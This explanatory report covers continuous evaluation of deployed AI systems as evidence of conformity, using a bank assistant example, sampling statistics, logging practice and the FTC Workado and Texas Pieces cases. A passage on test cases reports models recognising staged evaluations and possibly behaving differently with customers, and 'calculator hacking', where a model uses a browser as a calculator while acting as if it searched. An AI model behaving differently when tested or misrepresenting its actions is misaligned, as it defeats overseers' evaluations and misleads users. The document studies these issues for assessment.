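# Continuous Evaluation of AI Outputs for Quality and Bias as Evidence of Conformity

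## Conformity, evidence and evaluation after deployment

Continuous evaluation of an AI system is the repeated, planned scoring of its outputs while people use it. Evaluators record what the system produces, score a sample for quality and bias, and compare the scores from one period to the next. Companies can use the results to find faults. They can also use them as evidence of conformity, meaning evidence that the system meets requirements written in a law, a technical standard, a contract or a company's own statement about its product.

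A performance claim is a statement about how well a system works, for which uses and for whom. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or supplies it under its own name, makes this claim. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, has to decide how far to rely on the claim.

Suppose a bank offers its customers an AI assistant that answers 100,000 questions a month, 98% of them in English and 2% in Spanish. The bank (the deployer) bought the assistant from a software company (the provider), which claims that at least 95% of the answers are correct. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM) that the provider rents from a third company. An LLM is a program that generates text from patterns in its training data. Before answering, the assistant looks up information in the bank's documents, such as fee tables and card terms. The bank wants to know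 whether the 95% claim was true last month and whether it will still be true next year. These two questions need different evidence.

### What conformity means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a common vocabulary for people who test, certify and regulate products. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It does not define conformity itself, and includes a note to that effect. ISO's quality-management vocabulary defines conformity as "fulfilment of a requirement". The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces this 2015 wording on a glossary page, ERA's *Conformity*.

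The assistant conforms if at least 95% of its answers are correct, whether or not anybody has checked. Conformity assessment is the work of demonstrating whether it conforms, and ISO/IEC note that the outcome can be negative. The evidence can also be too thin to show either result. ISO/IEC allow for this by defining a decision as the conclusion that fulfilment "has or has not been demonstrated". A bank's failure to demonstrate 95% accuracy therefore does not show that the assistant falls short of it.

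Conformity assessment covers only specified requirements. The final draft of the 2026 edition of ISO's *Quality management* defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". Of these, only stated requirements count as specified. Customers may expect the assistant to be polite, but a conformity assessment will not cover politeness unless somebody writes it down as a requirement. The same draft defines quality as the degree to which an object's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, so a quality score means little unless the reader knows which requirements the scorer used.

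When a claim is itself being assessed, ISO/IEC's guidelines *Conformity assessment* (17035, 2024) distinguish two ways to confirm it. Verification establishes whether a claim about past results is true, while validation establishes whether a claim about future use is plausible. If the provider's 95% figure describes last month, it needs verification, and last month's answers are the right evidence. If the figure is a promise about next year, it needs validation, and those answers help only to the extent that the assistant and its use stay much the same. The guidelines add that the resulting statement is normally a one-off with no period of validity. To keep a statement of conformity valid over time, assessors need to repeat assessment activities systematically, which the 17000 vocabulary calls surveillance. Continuous evaluation is a natural source of evidence for surveillance.

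Checking a system only against its provider's claims can miss poor quality or bias. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, separates evaluations of whether a system performs as claimed from evaluations against criteria independent of the claim, such as whether outputs discriminate unlawfully. The first kind is better suited to a yes-or-no finding, and consumer protection law often provides remedies for false claims. But the provider chooses the claim, so a poor system can pass if the claim is modest enough. An assistant that meets a 95% target overall could also still serve one group of customers badly.

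### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC sort assessment activities by the assessor's relation to the object:

- If the software company scores its own assistant's answers, that is first-party assessment.
- If the bank scores them, as a user, that is second-party assessment.
- Third-party assessment requires somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the system, such as an outside laboratory.

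Even an outside consultant does first-party work when acting for the provider and under its control. If the bank engages the same consultant on the same terms, the work is second-party. The second-party group is wider than paying customers, because ISO/IEC count consumer advocacy organisations and regulators protecting the public among the bodies that represent users.

All three parties can test, but the statements of conformity they can issue differ. A provider's is a declaration and a third party's is a certification, while ISO/IEC have no special term for a customer's. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) makes the same division in its *conformity assessment approaches*, where only third parties can certify. Elsewhere, ANSI suggests third-party testing where the risks of non-compliance are high or the market demands it.

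The requirement should not depend on who checks it. The neutrality principle in *European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), requires drafters to write standards so that a supplier, a purchaser or an independent body could each assess conformity. But in practice the provider can see prompts, software versions and logs that an outside laboratory sees only on request, and the provider also has the most to gain from a high score. Most continuous evaluation will probably be first- or second-party work, because the outputs sit on the provider's or the deployer's servers. An outsider then depends heavily on the records those parties keep.

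### Testing, evaluation in use, service monitoring and audit

ISO/IEC defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. This definition covers scoring both before and after release, but the two yield different evidence.

Before release, the provider chooses questions, puts them to the assistant and compares its answers with known correct ones. Because the conditions are controlled, the provider can repeat the test and compare versions, but it has to guess what customers will ask. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience of validating AI applications in financial institutions to argue that such tests are "sampling instruments, not complete validation environments". A model can do well on general financial questions and still fail on one bank's internal policies or local terminology. This is a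 position paper and reports no experiment, but the point is fairly clear without one.

Evaluation in use scores the answers that real customers received. The questions are the right ones because customers asked them, but scoring is harder because nobody has prepared an answer key. *Continuous RAI Validator*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes an automated version (RAI stands for responsible AI). A component inside the running system compares outcomes with stated requirements, at a frequency the operator sets, and sends an alert when predefined conditions occur. CSIRO notes that the method works poorly for risks that are hard to quantify.

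Monitoring of service health covers response times, error messages and outages. It is the easiest of these activities to automate and the easiest to mistake for evidence of quality. An assistant can reply within a second and without technical errors for a whole month while quoting last year's overdraft fee every time. Conversely, Payzun and colleagues point out that a system with accurate answers can fail its users when peak loads overwhelm it or an outside model becomes unavailable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates "functionality" monitoring, which covers whether the system works as intended, from "operational" monitoring, which covers service health.

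In an audit, the auditor gathers information about a product, process or management system and judges objectively how far it fulfils requirements fixed beforehand. An auditor at the bank might examine how the bank evaluates its AI without scoring any answers, by checking who drew the sample, whether anyone left out bad weeks, and what the bank did when the scores fell.

### Why a test at release stops describing the system

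A test can stop reflecting the assistant's work even when the software stays the same. For example, customers may start asking about a new mortgage the bank has launched, or more of them may use Spanish after a branch opens in a district with many Spanish speakers. Engineers call such changes over time "drift", a term that also covers changes in the system itself.

The underlying model can change even when neither the bank nor the provider changes anything. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests leading models every day on just over a hundred short tasks with fixed answers, at a cost of under $50 for the complete set. In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to perform worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported changes made to the model after its release. In the main run, from 17 to 31 August, scores varied enough from day to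 day to change the models' ranking.

Some of that movement is probably noise. An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, and in a test of this size each answer that flips between right and wrong moves the score by about one percentage point. Without OpenAI's announcement, the July dip would be weak evidence. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a larger change from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy in identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. A daily test with fixed prompts can detect changes of this kind, but not the new mortgage.

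The provider also edits the prompt, the standing instructions it places in front of every customer's question. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) tested how additions to prompts affected how strictly outputs kept to a required data format, how well answers based on retrieved documents met citation and content rules, and how well the model followed instructions. The additions improved some of these and worsened others, so an edit that fixes one complaint can cause a fault that nobody was checking for. The paper recommends running the full test suite before any prompt change, then exposing only 5–10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours to catch faults the tests missed, and reversing the change if pass rates drop.

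Changes in connected data can also make an assistant's answers wrong. When the bank revises its fee table, the correct answer to an old question changes. If the assistant still retrieves the old table, the same answer that passed the release test is now wrong. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changing document collections together with new model versions and adjusted prompts, and concludes that validation has to be continuous. For high-risk uses, it suggests starting with a "shadow" deployment, in which the LLM runs alongside the existing workflow and staff record its outputs without at first acting on them.

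Even a clear improvement to an AI system can invalidate earlier evaluation results. Payzun and colleagues observe that a newer model may score higher on benchmarks but refuse different questions, cite sources differently or respond more slowly. They propose treating every replacement of a model, prompt template or retrieval component as a controlled change, then testing the system again on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios.

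Repeating the whole release test after every change can cost too much. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, a paper on standards for the EU's AI Act, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) agree that a single evaluation at launch is insufficient. They propose that standards specify what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs structured testing at intervals, and which changes require formal reassessment because they affect the system's purpose, risks or performance limits. Applying these categories to a bank's assistant requires judgement, and a sensible contract would define them before the first change.

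### From claim to decision

Continuous evaluation links the provider's claim to a decision about conformity through a chain of steps. For the bank's assistant it runs as follows.

1. **Claim.** The provider states that at least 95% of answers are correct.
2. **Requirement.** Provider and bank agree what "correct" means, over what period the figure must hold, and whether it must hold for Spanish answers taken alone.
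3. **Recorded outputs.** The bank stores questions and answers, together with the versions of the model, prompt and documents behind them.
4. **Sample.** People cannot carefully read 100,000 answers a month, so evaluators draw some of them. They treat Spanish questions as a separate stratum, a part of the traffic with its own sample and its own result, because a simple random draw would contain few of them.
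5. **Scores.** Human reviewers mark each sampled answer, or an LLM judge does, that is, a second language model set to score the first.
6. **Corrected estimate.** Judges make mistakes. People therefore score some of the same answers, and evaluators use the disagreements to correct the judge's figure and to state how uncertain it remains.
7. **Comparison over time.** Evaluators set the month's result beside earlier ones. They also rerun a reference set, a fixed collection of questions with agreed answers, which helps to tell a change in the assistant from a change in what customers ask.
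8. **Record.** The bank keeps the results and the way it obtained them, in enough detail for somebody who was not there to check.
9. **Decision.** A responsible person concludes whether the evidence demonstrates fulfilment of the requirement, and what should happen if it does not.

This order fits the general pattern in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide (number 17067) to assessment schemes. Assessors select what to examine, determine the facts, review whether the work was adequate, make a decision, and may then issue a statement of conformity. ISO/IEC call the decision "the defining activity of conformity assessment". A dashboard of monthly scores is useful for engineering, but the assessment is unfinished until someone makes a decision based on those scores.

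According to the draft, a test result applies only to the items tested, but a statement of conformity can cover the entire object. The reasoning is most open to challenge here, because somebody has to argue from the sampled answers to all 100,000, and from a past month to the months in which the statement will stand. ISO/IEC see a need for surveillance where an object can change significantly or a service runs continuously, and both are true of the assistant. They allow surveillance at intervals or continuously through automated monitoring, and they want enough of it to counteract any incentive to stop fulfilling the requirements. If later evidence is unfavorable, the body that issued the statement can suspend it for all or part of its scope. For example, it could suspend the statement for the bank assistant's answers in Spanish and keep it for answers in English.

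## Turning a performance claim into a requirement that can be tested

Two honest assessors could check the provider's claim that at least 95% of the assistant's answers are correct and reach opposite results. They might disagree about whether an answer whose facts match the bank's documents must also address the customer's question, and whether questions the assistant declined to answer count as failures or are left out. All of these readings fit the claim, so the provider and the bank have to agree on one before anyone draws a sample.

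### The parts of a testable requirement

A testable requirement fixes nine things, which the table applies to the bank's assistant.

| Part | What it settles | The bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Which quality matters | Correctness: the answer addresses the question and agrees with the bank documents then in force |
| Intended use | What the system is for | General questions from retail customers about accounts, cards and loans |
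| Population of inputs | Which inputs the result must hold for | All such questions from live service, with separate results for English and Spanish |
| Unit scored | What counts as one case | One answer, read together with the conversation before it |
| Metric | How scores become a number | Correct answers divided by all answers in scope |
| Threshold | The value to reach | 95% |
| Confidence level | How sure the assessor must be | 95%, one-sided |
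| Time window | The period the result must hold for | Each calendar month |
| Exclusions | What the assessor may leave out | Test messages from staff, and refusals that the bank's own policy demands |

The provider's claim is then that, in each calendar month, at least 95% of the assistant's answers to retail customers' questions about accounts, cards and loans are correct, in English and in Spanish separately. A sample demonstrates this if its one-sided 95% lower bound, explained below, is at least 95%.

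Each addition can change the result. Suppose 96% of the English answers are correct but only half of the Spanish ones. If 98% of the traffic is in English and the rest is in Spanish, the overall figure is 95.1%, and the original claim is true. The choice of window can also hide a problem, since an annual average of 95% could come from eleven months at 96% and one at 84%. The unit matters too, because if errors are independent, an assistant with 95% correct answers completes a five-answer conversation without a mistake only 77% of the time.

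Exclusions are the easiest part to abuse. An assistant that declines 10% of questions and answers 95% of the others correctly scores 95% if the declined questions are excluded and 85.5% if they count as failures. Some refusals are correct, such as when a customer asks for investment advice that the bank does not allow the assistant to give. An exclusion is easier to defend if the provider states it beforehand, since NTIA would have evaluators check a claim together with its "stated limitations".

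Technical standards can help much more with methods than with the threshold. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the numbers to sector standards. A clinical standard, for instance, could set the minimum shares of ill and healthy patients that a tool must classify correctly. The bank has to judge how much harm a wrong answer does. A threshold of 95% allows 5,000 wrong answers a month, and the metric gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a wrong loan rate. The bank may well want a second, stricter requirement for answers that can cost customers money.

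### Why a score is not yet a demonstration

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 answers, drawn at random from one month, and mark 965 as correct. The score is 96.5%, but another random draw would probably have given a slightly different one. The bank needs to know how low the accuracy across all 100,000 answers could plausibly be. A common way to estimate this is the normal approximation:

lower bound = p̂ − 1.645 × √( p̂ (1 − p̂) / n )

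Here p̂ is the share of correct answers in a sample of n answers. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's share and the true share. The factor 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the centre.

With 965 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is about 0.58 percentage points and the lower bound is about 95.5%, which supports the claim. If reviewers read only 400 answers and mark 386 as correct, the score is still 96.5%, but the standard error rises to 0.92 points and the lower bound falls to 94.99%, just below the threshold. One more correct answer would have raised the bound to 95.3%.

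When results are this close, anyone who chooses the method afterwards can pick one that gives the verdict they want. The normal approximation also gives slightly favourable results when accuracy is close to 100%. An exact calculation, which uses the probability of each possible number of errors, puts the two bounds at about 95.4% and 94.6%. The requirement should therefore specify both the formula and the confidence level.

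The threshold and the confidence level both happen to be 95% here. The threshold is the accuracy required of the assistant, and the confidence level measures how reliably the test rejects an assistant that falls short. If the assistant's true accuracy were just below 95%, a test like this would wrongly pass it about one time in twenty.

The number of answers reviewers need to read depends mostly on how far the true accuracy is above the threshold. An assistant with a true accuracy of 96.5%, only slightly above the threshold, would pass in about 78% of months with samples of 1,000 answers. One with a true accuracy of 98% would pass in about 97% of months with samples of only 400.

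The Spanish answers are harder to test because a simple random draw of 1,000 answers would contain only about 20 of them. Even if reviewers marked all 20 as correct, that would be weak evidence, because an assistant that gets only 86% of Spanish answers right would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. To support a 95% claim, reviewers would need at least 59 Spanish answers, all of them correct, and more than that if they found even one error.

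### Rare failures and the rule of three

The normal approximation fails for a perfect score. If the assistant answers all 20 test questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the lower bound is 100%, even though the assistant could still get other questions wrong. This matters most for serious failures that should almost never happen, such as revealing another customer's account details.

If such a failure has probability p in each answer, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%:

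(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3.0, so the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 independent cases, the upper bound is near 0.1%. At 100,000 answers a month, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean that the assistant revealed 100 customers' details each month. If reviewers find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for the same sample.

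The cases have to be independent. If the 3,000 answers come from 300 conversations of ten answers each, and answers within a conversation tend to fail together, the evidence is worth closer to 300 cases and the bound rises to about 1%. Reviewers also have to recognise failures. If they miss half of them, the bound for 3,000 independent cases doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Errors made by LLM judges need a separate correction.

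### Who carries the burden of proof

All these calculations test whether the data are strong enough to reject the assumption that the assistant falls short. An alarm is based on the opposite assumption, that the assistant is fine, and goes off only when a score falls far enough to suggest otherwise.

The sample with 386 correct answers out of 400 does not demonstrate 95% accuracy, because its lower bound is below 95%. It also would not trigger an alarm that goes off only when the upper bound is below 95%, because its upper bound is 98%. The data are compatible both with an assistant that meets the requirement and with one that narrowly misses it.

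Small samples widen this gap. If the bank read only 100 answers a month, the same alarm would go off only when 90 or fewer were correct. An assistant with a true accuracy of 90% makes twice as many errors as the requirement allows, yet it would not trigger the alarm in about 45% of months. A bank that read no answers would never have an alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore does not demonstrate conformity. A provider also gains from smaller samples if it only has to avoid alarms, but from larger ones if it has to demonstrate accuracy.

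A test that presumes failure can also reject an assistant that conforms. The assistant with a true accuracy of 96.5% passes a test on 1,000 answers in about 78% of months, so it would pass twelve months in a row only about 5% of the time. Letting the provider pick its best month would be worse, because an assistant just below the threshold would pass at least one of twelve tests about 46% of the time. If reviewers instead combine three months into one sample of 3,000, the conforming assistant passes over 99% of the time and they read no more answers, but a bad month takes longer to detect. A sensible contract might use monthly scores to raise alarms and quarterly scores to demonstrate conformity, and would change the requirement's time window to a quarter.

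The law can also shift the burden of proof. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal can claim a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the provider must still comply but can refer to a shared method instead of defending each part of its own. It would still need any results the method calls for.

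### Translating a law into benchmarks

Some requirements start from a law, and legal wording can be vaguer than a provider's claim. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", which is too vague for an engineer to test. It also obliges providers to declare the accuracy of these systems.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to make the Act measurable for LLMs. It sorts the Act's provisions under six ethical principles from the preamble, such as transparency and technical robustness, and derives 18 technical requirements from these. It attaches public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, to the 12 requirements that benchmarks can measure.

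The Act's demand for robustness, for example, became a requirement called "Robustness and Predictability". One of its tests rewrites a multiple-choice exam with spelling mistakes, dialect or paraphrases and records how much the model's results change. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system is tested with 74 scenarios containing yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model denies being human.

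Guldimann and colleagues ran the suite on 12 models. They scored every result from 0 to 1 and took unweighted averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average by principle, 0.84, and Llama 2-7B tied for the lowest, 0.72. Guldimann and colleagues write that they cannot draw conclusions about compliance from these scores until concrete standards exist, and they stress that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software.

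Of the nine parts, the framework supplies the properties, metrics and fixed sets of inputs. It does not supply a threshold or a confidence level, and it cannot specify the intended use. It also tests the model in isolation. It derives no technical requirement from the principle of human oversight, because that principle concerns how people deploy and control a system. For the bank, the tests would leave out the document search, the provider's prompt and the staff who take over difficult questions, any of which could determine whether a customer gets the right answer.

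Some of the benchmarks were also poor measures of the legal requirement. Every model scored 1 on protecting personal data, because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them. Without access to the training data, the researchers had to guess which personal details a model might have stored. Every model scored 0 on traceability, because none came with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI-written text. For interpretability, the suite measured how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, which is useful but does little to help bank staff understand an answer.

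The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. According to the code page for *COMPL-AI*, a project by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, the developers are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or that models may have seen in training. They also want to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Several tests now score the model's full written answers instead of the probabilities it gave each option, and the developers warn against comparing scores from the old and new versions, even on the same benchmark.

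COMPL-AI's list of requirements has held up better than its scores. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the French bank BNP Paribas uses to review LLMs before deployment. The dashboard keeps all 18 requirements, scores the 12 measurable ones and covers another by measuring the energy that each test run consumes. Human reviewers or declaration forms cover the other five.

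VERA's developers also had to choose thresholds, and they divided scores into bands at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues state that these cut-offs are policy choices and do not come from the Act. Their trial on four models shows why readers need the definition behind each number. A capability score of 0.80 meant that a model had passed four of five benchmarks by an internal threshold, not that it had answered 80% of questions correctly. All four models scored 1.00 on robustness because a simpler check had replaced the proper test. They all scored 0.728 on privacy because the scan read 230 artificial documents and never tested the models. The dashboard marks the substitute check on robustness, but someone who looked only at the overall score would not see it.

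### Workado: accurate on which texts?

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a case that depended on the population of inputs. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers and other writers. Its website advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems.

The FTC's *Complaint* traces this figure to an open-source model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and trained on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado relied on the students' published results for academic text. It had not built or adjusted the model, or tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers submitted. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the best accuracy was 74.5% and the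 model correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

These last two figures use different metrics. Accuracy is the share of all texts classified correctly, while 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model identified. If both came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human ones correctly. But when the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it gave 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content and said the product did no better than a coin toss. That comparison is fair for AI-written text but probably much too harsh for human text, because a coin toss would wrongly flag half of it.

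Workado's claim does not hold even allowing for the confusion, because 74.5% is also far below 98.3%. The advertised number may have been right for research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, but Workado applied it to other kinds of text and to other AI systems without evidence for either.

In August 2025 the FTC approved a final order by a 3–0 vote. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* contains no fine, but it bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" whenever it makes or repeats them. This places the burden of proof on the company. The complaint had done the same by alleging that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company could not substantiate it at the time.

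The order also lists the records Workado must keep, many of which match the parts of a testable requirement. They include the test protocol, the reasons for the chosen metrics, the test data, the number of texts of each kind in the data, and the steps taken to keep training data out of the test. Workado must also keep its reasons for considering the test data suitable for the expected uses, and any evidence that contradicts its claims.

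Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require testing by independent third parties. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint, so Workado can rely on its own tests if they are good enough. The agency's earlier notice, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), said the company would have to post a statement of its supporting evidence on its website. The final order does not include that requirement, so customers are less able to check a claim themselves.

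### Pieces Technologies: what counts as a severe error?

The dispute in the Texas case was about the metric. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that an AI system has made up. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's September 2024 press release announcing the settlement.

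The Attorney General's investigation concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement does not define a severe hallucination, give an error rate of its own or explain how investigators reached their conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the advertised figure was. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how much to rely on them.

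The company disputes the state's account. According to Healthcare Dive, Pieces said in a statement that it believed its error rate was accurate, and in its own press release that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, not a financial settlement. In a statement to HIPAA Journal, it denied wrongdoing and said the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. The case therefore did not establish that the claimed rate was false.

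The claim would have been hard to test anyway. Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, so the two claims differ only in the definitions of "critical" and "severe", which determine which errors count. An invented allergy in a summary is presumably severe, but reviewers could disagree about a wrong scan date. At such a low rate, a handful of disputed cases would change the result.

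By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error. With one such error, it takes about 470,000. Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had announced more than 5.4 million. At the advertised limit, about 54 of these would contain a severe hallucination. But the summaries tested would also have to be checked against the patients' records. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, and the reviewers would have to catch practically every severe error.

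## Recording and sampling outputs in use

Reviewers can't check an AI-generated hospital summary without the patient's record, or an answer about overdraft fees without the fee table in force when the customer asked. By the time they read the answer, the bank may have revised the table and the provider may have replaced the model, so what they can score depends on what was stored at the time.

### What to store with each answer

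For the bank's assistant, a usable log would hold the following.

| Item | Content | Why reviewers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and the conversation before it | "And for the other card?" means nothing alone |
| Output | The exact text shown, including refusals and error messages | Failures missing from the log are also missing from the failure rate |
| Time | Date and time of the answer | It identifies the documents then in force |
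| Versions | Model, prompt, settings and search component | Reviewers can trace an error to the version that made it |
| Retrieved documents | The passages the search returned | A wrong document and a misread document need different repairs |
| Tool calls | Requests to other systems, such as a branch finder, and their replies | The same request may get a different reply tomorrow |
| Human correction | What a staff member told the customer instead | It sometimes supplies the correct answer |
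| Group labels | Language, and whether the customer used the app or the website | Evaluators can sample each group separately |
| Selection | Whether evaluators drew the answer, and with what probability | The estimates below need these probabilities |

Recorded tool replies make later experiments possible, but they are easy to overlook because the customer never sees them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock replay", which reruns a recorded case with a new model or prompt and supplies the tool replies from the original run. Since the data are the same, a different conclusion must come from the new model or prompt, or from the model's ordinary randomness. The method fails if the new version makes a request that the old one never made, because the log holds no reply to it.

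In the bank's case, three companies hold parts of this record. The bank has the question and the displayed answer, the software company has the prompt and the retrieved passages, and the company that rents out the model knows which version ran. Evaluators can join the parts if each question gets an identification number that is passed along with every request. Otherwise they would have to match entries by time, which fails when two customers ask about overdrafts at the same moment. The bank also has to protect the joined record from later changes.

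Practitioners described fragmented logs, among other problems, to Rao and colleagues for their NIST report on monitoring, AI 800-4. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

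The difficulties raised in every category were a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, little exchange of information between companies, high costs and too few qualified staff. For functionality, the main barriers included drift and a shortage of "ground truth", meaning agreed correct answers to score against. Operational and compliance monitoring made up smaller shares of the material than the other categories. These findings record expert opinion and cannot show how common each problem is. The workshop quotations come from notes, not recordings, and the report gives a total of over 250 participants, although the attendances it lists add up to 216.

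### Where test cases come from

A reference set helps show whether the assistant itself has changed, but its score does not estimate how often customers get a wrong answer, because somebody chose the questions rather than sampling them at random from those customers ask.

The choice of sample can matter a great deal. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting whether a new OpenAI model would misbehave more or less than the last one. One used prompts that had provoked bad behaviour before. The other took a uniform random sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the hand-picked prompts correctly predicted the direction of change 54% of the time, and the random sample 92%.

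Frontier models, the most capable ones available, also often recognise staged tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. A provider cannot assume that a model will behave the same way with customers as it does in a staged test, so it needs live outputs to support a claim about live performance. The risk of a difference is probably greater for conduct such as honesty about mistakes than for quoting a card fee.

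A random sample of live traffic can be used to estimate the failure rate that customers experience, because every answer had a known chance of selection. But it measures rare failures poorly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method, which also starts from a random sample, cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At the bank, that rate would mean one such answer every two months.

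Reviewing cases flagged by customers or automatic filters finds faults quickly but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many there are. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of a month's 100,000 answers. If 40% of the flagged answers and 3% of the others are wrong, the flagged group contains 400 errors and the rest contains 2,970, so a team that read only flagged answers would miss about seven in eight errors.

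The provider can also run a new version alongside the current one on live questions, showing customers only the current version's answers. Because both versions answer the same questions, the comparison is more precise than one between two separate samples, and it reveals what the update breaks. If the old version gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the new one 960, the update might have fixed 30 answers and broken 20. The provider cannot learn from this test how customers would have reacted to the hidden answers. Engineers must also prevent the hidden version from taking real actions, such as ordering a second replacement card.

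OpenAI uses a similar method with stored conversations. According to OpenAI, its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much worse. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live environments. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

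### Why complaints cannot give a failure rate

Few users rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that users rated about 0.6% of some 36,000 turns in nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant and counted 65 explicit dislikes, against 10,337 cases in which users repeated their question. Some of those users must have had reasons other than dissatisfaction, but the gap suggests that most dissatisfied users never press the dislike button.

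The chance that a customer rates an answer depends on the answer's quality. This is a bigger problem than the low response rate, which alone would only make the estimate imprecise. Suppose 5,000 of the bank's 100,000 answers are wrong, and customers rate 4% of the wrong answers and 0.2% of the correct ones. If they always judge correctly, the bank receives 200 thumbs-down and 190 thumbs-up, so only 49% of ratings are positive although 95% of the answers are correct. Now suppose that 10,000 answers are wrong and customers rate only 2% of them, but still rate 0.2% of the correct ones. The bank again receives 200 thumbs-down, with 180 thumbs-up, so the share of positive ratings falls only to 47% although the error rate has doubled.

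Real customers do not always judge outputs correctly, either. If an output contains last year's overdraft fee, the customer has no reason to object until the bank charges this year's.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested whether statistical methods can correct the bias. The study used a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores standing in for true quality, and simulated users who were more likely to rate some topics and experiences than others. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. More complex models, which grouped answers by topic and reweighted them, still missed by 22 to 33 points unless the researchers supplied outside information about response rates. With that information, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points, still far too large to test a 95% claim.

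Even the direction of the bias in user feedback is hard to predict. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. But *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that likes outnumbered dislikes by 407 to 283 on a public tool that comments on research papers.

Medicines regulators have the same difficulty with side effects. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that its reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events". The agency does not receive a report of every event, and publicity can affect whether people report one.

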